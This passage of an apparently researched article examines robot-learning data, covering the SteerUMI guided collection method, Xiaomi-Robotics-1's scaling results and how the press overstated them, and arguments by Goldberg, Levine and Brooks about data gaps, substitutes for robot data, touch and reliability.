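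To allow for different ways of doing a task, the server draws ten predictions $\hat a^{(1)}, \dots, \hat a^{(10)}$ and compares them with the person's movement $a$ using a score from an earlier system, *HIL-UMI* (2026):

$$E = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} d(\hat a^{(m)}, a) \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m \neq n} d(\hat a^{(m)}, \hat a^{(n)})$$

where $M$ is the number of predictions and $d$ measures the distance between two movements. The first term is the average distance from the person's movement. The second gives credit for predictions that differ from one another. In the earlier example of a box and a tap, suppose the person passes 5 centimetres to the left of the tap. A model that always steers into the tap scores 5. One that makes five predictions on the left and five on the right scores $5 - 2.8 = 2.2$, so the software correctly treats it as the better model. The mean squared error would have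 ranked them the other way round.

When the score passes a threshold, the software marks the place in the headset and keeps the recording from that moment to the end. In later rounds, the collector sees the model's predicted paths and the marked places, and records more examples around them. The server trains the model on equal amounts of new and old data before the next round.

The team tested this on five two-armed tasks against ordinary UMI collection, with the same number of training episodes per round. A score of 1 means the robot completed every step. After the last round, SteerUMI scored 0.95 on folding towels, compared with 0.64 for ordinary collection. The scores were 0.94 and 0.79 on stacking cubes, and 0.85 and 0.64 on capping a pen. On folding clothes, ordinary collection lowered the model's score from 0.83 to 0.78, while SteerUMI reached 1.00. Across the five tasks, SteerUMI's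 average score was 0.199 higher, a relative advantage of 28.6 percent.

The same number of episodes can take different amounts of work to collect. In the cube task, only every second attempt revealed a weakness and counted, so collecting 100 useful episodes took about 100 minutes, in which ordinary collection could have produced 200. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the extra 100 similar episodes might have added little, but Xu and colleagues did not compare 100 useful episodes with 200 ordinary ones.

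Concentrating on weak spots can also make a model worse. When collectors had no headset guidance and corrected the model as they saw fit, its success rate after one round fell from 80 to 40 percent at folding clothes and from 40 to 15 percent at stacking cubes. With guidance, the rates rose to 90 and 55 percent. Xu and colleagues think the unguided corrections strayed too far from what the model already did, so learning them disrupted its existing skills.

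All of this happened in post-training, with 50 to 120 episodes per round and one task at a time. To use the method for a corpus like Xiaomi's, a company would have to run it across hundreds of tasks and places. The model would also have to be fairly competent from the start, because a weak model differs from the collector almost everywhere, so its mistakes give little guidance about what to record next.

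## Why Xiaomi and the press called data the main limit

Nearly every group that has published a test of adding data has found that it helps. Xiaomi goes further, writing on its project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* that "scarcity, more than anything else, has capped how far policy models could scale". A policy model chooses a robot's movements. Much of the press repeated Xiaomi's claim, often in simpler and bolder terms.

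### Three claims about robot data

Xiaomi's account combines three claims:

- Robot data is scarce because teleoperation is slow and expensive.
- The data that exists is repetitive and covers few tasks and places.
- Adding data now improves a robot model more than enlarging the model does.

There is good evidence that robot data is scarce. Teleoperated data costs several times as much per hour as data from portable devices, and the best-known public robot datasets have a few thousand hours at most. But money can overcome this kind of scarcity. Ant Lingbo had 50,000 hours of robot data by the month of Xiaomi's release.

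The technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, calls teleoperated data "highly redundant" but doesn't measure how repetitive existing data is. The description is plausible for robots that rarely leave a laboratory, but teleoperation doesn't have to be repetitive. Xiaomi recorded its own 7,200 hours with robots in real homes, and it describes those homes and tasks as diverse. Handheld recordings can also become repetitive if a company pays collectors by the usable hour.

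Only the claim about model size depends on the scaling experiments, and Xiaomi words it cautiously. The technical report suggests that models with billions of parameters "may already be sufficient" for the data. The evidence comes from prediction errors in experiments with 20,000 hours of data or less, but in the robot trials model size mattered about as much as data. Xiaomi used only a fifth of its recordings in the scaling experiments because it was short of compute.

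One of these claims can be true without the others. If handheld recordings became free, data would no longer be scarce, but another thousand hours of dishwashing might add little, and a larger model might be a better investment. Scarcity helps explain why robot models have lagged behind language models, but a company that already has 100,000 hours can't decide what to buy next based on scarcity alone.

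### The analogy with language models

Xiaomi calls it "natural and appealing" for robotics to follow the same path as language models. The company also adopts their two-stage training, in which a model first learns from broad data and then learns to follow instructions.

For language models, The Decoder explains, the usual rule is that model size and data should grow at about the same rate to make the best use of a fixed compute budget. A common approximation for the compute $C$ needed to train one is

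$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. With four times the compute, a developer could make the model four times as large, use four times as much text, or double both. The rule favours doubling both. According to The Decoder, researchers reported in March that the balance is different for models that process images, where extra data helps far more than extra size. The Decoder considers Xiaomi's result a match for that finding.

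But Xiaomi did not compare ways of spending a fixed compute budget. Going from 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters roughly doubles the compute for each training step, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings leaves it unchanged. The Decoder equates model size with compute when it reports that more data brought much bigger gains than more compute. Compute can also be used to train for longer, which would probably have improved the model trained on 20,000 hours without any new data or parameters.

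The analogy has other weaknesses. People wrote the text on the internet for their own reasons, and 辛 describes it as almost free for language model developers. A robotics company has to pay someone for every new hour of handheld recording. Language models also learn from text and produce text, while Xiaomi's model learns from the movements of people's hands and has to produce those of a robot. Some of what it needs, such as data on driving the robot's base, would be missing however many handheld recordings Xiaomi collected.

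Xiaomi acknowledges part of this later in the technical report, where it writes that scaling robot learning "differs fundamentally" from scaling on web data. But the differences it describes are the cost of robot data and its lack of variety.

### What the press reported

The Decoder's headline, that "more data beats bigger models", fits Xiaomi's results for prediction error. The article also reports this pattern on physical robots, but there, doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added 6 points to the success rate, while doubling the model from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters added 14. The article describes a rise from about 25 to 75 percent as training data increased, without mentioning that the lower figure is for a model trained on no handheld data.

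三北 writes that experiments showed the "power" of the 100,000 hours, with textbook gains from scale, but the next sentence says that Xiaomi tested a range of 2,500 to 20,000 hours. The article also credits Xiaomi with China's first fairly complete, systematic test of a scaling law for robot models. That claim is debatable because Liu and colleagues had already fitted a scaling law, though theirs did not cover success on robots. The headline omits "China" and "fairly complete", making the claim a world first despite Generalist's earlier results.

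According to 辛, Xiaomi confirmed the scaling law. Part of his definition of such a law is that performance won't easily hit a ceiling. Xiaomi's trials covered four amounts of handheld data, and the gains were already shrinking, so the trials can't rule out a ceiling at 50,000 hours or even 30,000.

The Russian site SecurityLab made the strongest claims. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Xiaomi скормила роботу 100 000 часов видео*, says that Xiaomi fed a robot 100,000 hours of video and that the robot crushed all its competitors. The word "video" leaves out the recorded movements, which make the data useful for training, though the article describes them correctly. The subheading adds that the model learned household tasks in a few hours while other robots take years. Those few hours are the demonstrations for each new task, and the model had already trained on about 110,000 hours of other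 data.

Some articles also contain factual slips:

| Article | Claim | Xiaomi's published results |
|---|---|---|
| 辛 | 57.4 percent on RoboCasa | 57.4 percent on RoboCasa365, 74.5 percent on RoboCasa |
| 辛 | Far ahead of π0.5 on all four new tasks | 8 successes to 7 on box packing with the smaller set of demonstrations |
| 三北 | Google and other teams held the RoboCasa365 record | ABot-M0.6 held it |
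| 三北 | Far better than models trained from scratch on new tasks | Both comparison models had pre-training |

These errors are small, and the first understates Xiaomi's score. But beating Google sounds more impressive than beating ABot-M0.6, and comparing Xiaomi's model with untrained ones would make the benefit of Xiaomi's pre-training look like a benefit of pre-training in general.

The shortest articles were the most accurate. TechNode reported the August release and the hours of training data but made no claim about what limits robots. 凤凰网科技's launch-day brief on *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* gives the tested range of 2,500 to 20,000 hours and doesn't call data a bottleneck.

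### Why the story spread

Xiaomi's own wording encouraged this coverage. The project page has the line "Breaking the data barrier" near the top and describes success on real robots as rising "steadily and predictably". It omits the 20,000-hour limit and the technical report's remark that the gains moderate. A journalist who read only the project page could easily have assumed that the curves covered the whole corpus.

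The figure of 100,000 hours also helped focus attention on data, because it is large, round and easy to put in a headline. The controlled tests used a fifth of those hours, but that takes longer to explain. 凤凰网科技 used the 100,000-hour figure again when the code came out in August.

The Chinese articles also appeared quickly. At 12:15 on 16 July, the National Business Daily published a news flash on *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* that relayed a post from Xiaomi's official account. 辛's article followed at 14:57 and 三北's at 16:05. Nobody outside the company could test the model that afternoon, because Xiaomi released it 20 days later, and neither writer quotes an independent roboticist. The two writers probably drew on the same press material, since both use the same unusual word for Xiaomi's lead on RoboDojo (断档式, roughly "leaving a gap behind it") and both describe a closed loop of "body, data and model".

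Readers already knew a similar story from language models. 三北 opens with a prediction by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a "ChatGPT moment" for physical AI was coming, and ends by suggesting that it may be close. In this story, scale produced ChatGPT, robots lacked the data to scale, and Xiaomi had now found the data.

The timing of Xiaomi's announcements supported this account. The company reported the results of its humanoid robot's work in a car factory on 14 July, then introduced its image generator, U0, on 15 July and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 16 July. 辛 presents the three as parts of one plan, with the humanoid as the body, U0 as the answer to scarce data, and the new model as the brain.

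### A gap of 100,000 years

Concern about robot data is much older than Xiaomi's model. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial for the journal *Science Robotics*, estimates how long a person would need to read or view the data behind a large vision-language model. His answer is about 100,000 years. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, a token is three-quarters of a word, and a person reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping:

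$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{250 \times 525{,}600} \approx 86{,}000 \text{ years}$$

The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of in 2025 had about one year of data. The next table gives the sizes of some larger collections in years.

| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's scaling experiments | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| Xiaomi's pre-training corpus | 100,000 | 11.4 |
| Generalist's data for GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 |
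| JD's two-year target for human video | 10 million | 1,140 |
| Goldberg's estimate for a vision-language model | 877 million | 100,000 |

Goldberg calculates that collecting a robot dataset of that size at the 2025 rate would take 100,000 years. Collection has sped up a great deal since then. Mifeng's chief executive says his largest customers want up to 100,000 hours of data a week. At that rate, one customer would receive 100,000 years of data in about 170 years.

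Handheld grippers also weaken one of Goldberg's assumptions. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says that eight hours of teleoperation add only eight hours of data. According to JD's He He, the yield in practice has been lower, at one usable hour, compared with about three for a shift with handheld grippers. Goldberg's editorial covers teleoperation, simulation, internet video and data from working robots, but not handheld devices, even though a company can use thousands of them without buying a robot.

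Robots may not need as many years of data as language models. An hour of reading covers about 15,000 words, while an hour of robot data at ten steps a second has 36,000 images, many nearly identical. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also started from a vision-language model, so it didn't have to learn what a shoe is from handheld recordings. Goldberg, however, expects robots to need more data than chatbots because physical work is more complex. His estimate gives a sense of how small robot datasets are, but it isn't a target developers must reach.

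### Could engineering close the gap?

Goldberg accepts that models trained on enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts that the public and investors will wait that long. He proposes getting robots working now with conventional engineering, meaning methods that people can check step by step, such as calculating the joint angles for a given hand position or planning a path around obstacles. These robots could then collect data while they earn money.

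His example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort packages. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data, or about 193,000 hours, nearly twice as much as Xiaomi's corpus. Customers paid for the work that produced it. But because the data comes from one kind of job, it would be much less useful for tidying a sofa than for stacking packages, which Ambi used it to teach its machines to do.

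HexaShell, the agent that outscored Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on RoboCasa365, supports part of Goldberg's case because it uses ordinary geometry to position the arm. But it also relies on GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on an enormous amount of data, probably little of it from robots. This suggests that a shortage of robot data matters less when a general-purpose model can do the planning.

Roboticists are divided over how far data alone can take them. In May 2025, a robotics conference in Atlanta closed with a debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) later summarized it for *Science Robotics* in *Data will solve robotics and automation*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* lists six speakers from four institutions. Who is right depends partly on what it means to "solve" robotics, a question raised in *Maybe Data Really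 is All You Need*, a blog post whose title favours the data side. Robots built with conventional engineering and a narrow dataset can already sort packages for paying customers, but nobody has a robot that can do every chore in every home.

### Levine's case against substitutes

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, agrees that data is crucial but wants it to come from robots. In his 2025 essay "Sporks of AGI", he argues that simulation, videos of people and handheld grippers are poor replacements for robot experience. He compares them to a spork, which combines a spoon and a fork but does neither job very well.

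Levine points out that an engineer has to design a way to connect the substitute to the robot. With UMI, the connection consists of matching fingers, a matching camera view and movements relative to the gripper. Only behaviour that is possible with both the substitute and the robot can transfer. A more capable model also gets better at telling a person's recordings from a robot's, so it can learn to act differently in each case, and less of what it learns from people carries over. Engineers can hide the differences, for example by keeping the arm out of the picture, but this also removes information the model could have used. Levine would therefore use substitutes to supplement robot data but not to replace it.

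Xiaomi's results partly rebut his argument. With the same post-training on robot data, handheld pre-training raised the success rate from 26 to 75 percent, so a substitute for robot data can add a great deal. But Xiaomi concedes his main point in practice, because it trained every model on robot data before running it on a robot. RDT2 comes closest to a counterexample, since it trained on handheld data alone, but it managed only simple tasks.

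If Levine is right about more capable models, handheld data should help large models less than small ones. Xiaomi's largest model did best overall after handheld pre-training, but larger models usually do better anyway, so this result doesn't test his claim. The 5.1-billion-parameter model is the only one Xiaomi also tested without handheld data. Testing the other two sizes without it would show whether the gain from handheld data shrinks as models grow.

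Some readers objected to the essay in its comments. One considered it close to a tautology that the best thing to train on is the real thing, and asked how much of it a robot needs, pointing out that tennis players can learn most of their skills in drills before playing strong opponents. Levine replied that those who found the essay obvious were split about evenly between thinking it obviously right and obviously wrong. Another reader argued that for humanoid robots with fingers, gripper recordings are an even worse substitute than recordings of human hands. That could become a problem for Xiaomi if it wants its humanoid to use fingers, because its corpus shows people working with two-jawed grippers.

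Levine has a stake in this because his company builds robot models that compete with Xiaomi's. In Dwarkesh's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine predicts that robots in use will improve themselves with the data they collect, and his median estimate for robots that can run a household on their own is 2030. In Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, from May 2026, he was still stressing the need for the right real-world data. Goldberg also wants to learn from data collected by working robots, but he expects general-purpose robots to take much longer. The two differ mainly over how to make robots useful enough to start collecting data.

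### Touch and hands

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks most companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that no amount of video of people's hands can teach a robot human dexterity, because so much of that dexterity depends on touch.

He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers anaesthetized her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long, although she could still see and feel the forces in her muscles. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, with about 1,000 in each fingertip.

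Brooks also argues against the analogy with language models. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all succeeded with data in forms that people had already developed for recording and sending speech, pictures and writing. Engineers knew which parts of a sound signal mattered, for example, because telephone companies had spent decades finding out what listeners needed to hear. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch and play it back, so more hours of data could still leave out the information robots need.

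This applies to Xiaomi's corpus as well. In its technical report, Xiaomi cites a handheld gripper with touch sensors but doesn't say that its own recordings include touch data. Its model takes only images, text and the robot's state as input. People holding a UMI gripper feel some resistance through the handle and adjust their movements to it, so the recordings include those adjustments. The robot has to reproduce them without feeling the resistance that caused them.

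However, Xiaomi's largest gains came on shoe storage, which involves a lot of contact, and Xiaomi has not mentioned using any touch data for it. The woman with numb fingertips also lit her match eventually. Cameras are evidently enough for many household jobs, especially if the robot can work slowly. Brooks's argument applies more strongly to tasks such as buttoning a shirt. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) also discusses friction and touch among the reasons physical work is so hard to learn.

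Hardware is another limit. Brooks points out that most robot hands still have two parallel jaws, as they did in the 1960s, and that hands with jointed fingers haven't been strong or durable enough for industry. Handheld grippers avoid this problem by giving the person the same simple jaws as the robot. But a robot can't learn from two-jaw recordings how to turn a screw between its fingertips, even if it later gets better hands. Brooks has an interest in this argument too, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes for investment with makers of the humanoids he criticizes.

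### How reliable does a robot have to be?

Xiaomi's best model succeeded 79 percent of the time in its trials. A household robot with that success rate would still need someone nearby. If it had five such jobs to do in an evening, and each failure were independent, it would finish all five on 31 percent of evenings. To finish all five on 90 percent of evenings, it would have to succeed at each job about 98 percent of the time.

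Handheld data alone would be a very slow way to reach a 2.1 percent failure rate. In Xiaomi's trials, each doubling of the data cut failures by about 19 percent. If that continued, reducing failures from 25 to 2.1 percent would take nearly 12 more doublings, or about 69 million hours of recordings. A forecast this far beyond the data is little more than an illustration, but it shows that more data can help without being enough. Generalist reports 99 percent success on several tasks, but a larger corpus was only one of the changes behind that result.

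### Generalization or recall?

A larger corpus makes it harder to tell whether a robot has learned something general or is repeating what people did in a similar recording. The Decoder raises this problem for both Xiaomi and Physical Intelligence. Xiaomi's rising success rates don't resolve it, because they could also come from a model that only recalled similar scenes.

Suppose a robot succeeds only if at least one home in its training data is similar enough to the new one, and each training home has a 1 in 500 chance of being a match. With $n$ training homes, its success rate is

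$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^n$$

This gives 39 percent with 250 homes, 63 percent with 500, 86 percent with 1,000 and 98 percent with 2,000. The curve rises and then levels off, although the robot never learns to handle a home unlike those in its data.

The difference might not matter to people with ordinary kitchens, but it would matter to someone whose cupboards open in an unusual way. It would also matter to a company deciding what to record next, because a model that depends on close matches needs recordings of every kind of cupboard, while one that generalizes needs only a varied sample.

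Xiaomi could test this by removing every recording of, say, sliding doors from the corpus, training again and seeing whether the robot can still open one. Without retraining, it could check whether the robot succeeds less often in homes that are less like those in the corpus.

The benchmarks give only partial evidence. Xiaomi's clear lead on RoboCasa365's unfamiliar combinations of skills suggests some ability to generalize. But the benchmark's designers could exclude these combinations only from their own demonstrations, and people may well have done many of the same kitchen jobs in Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of real-life recordings.
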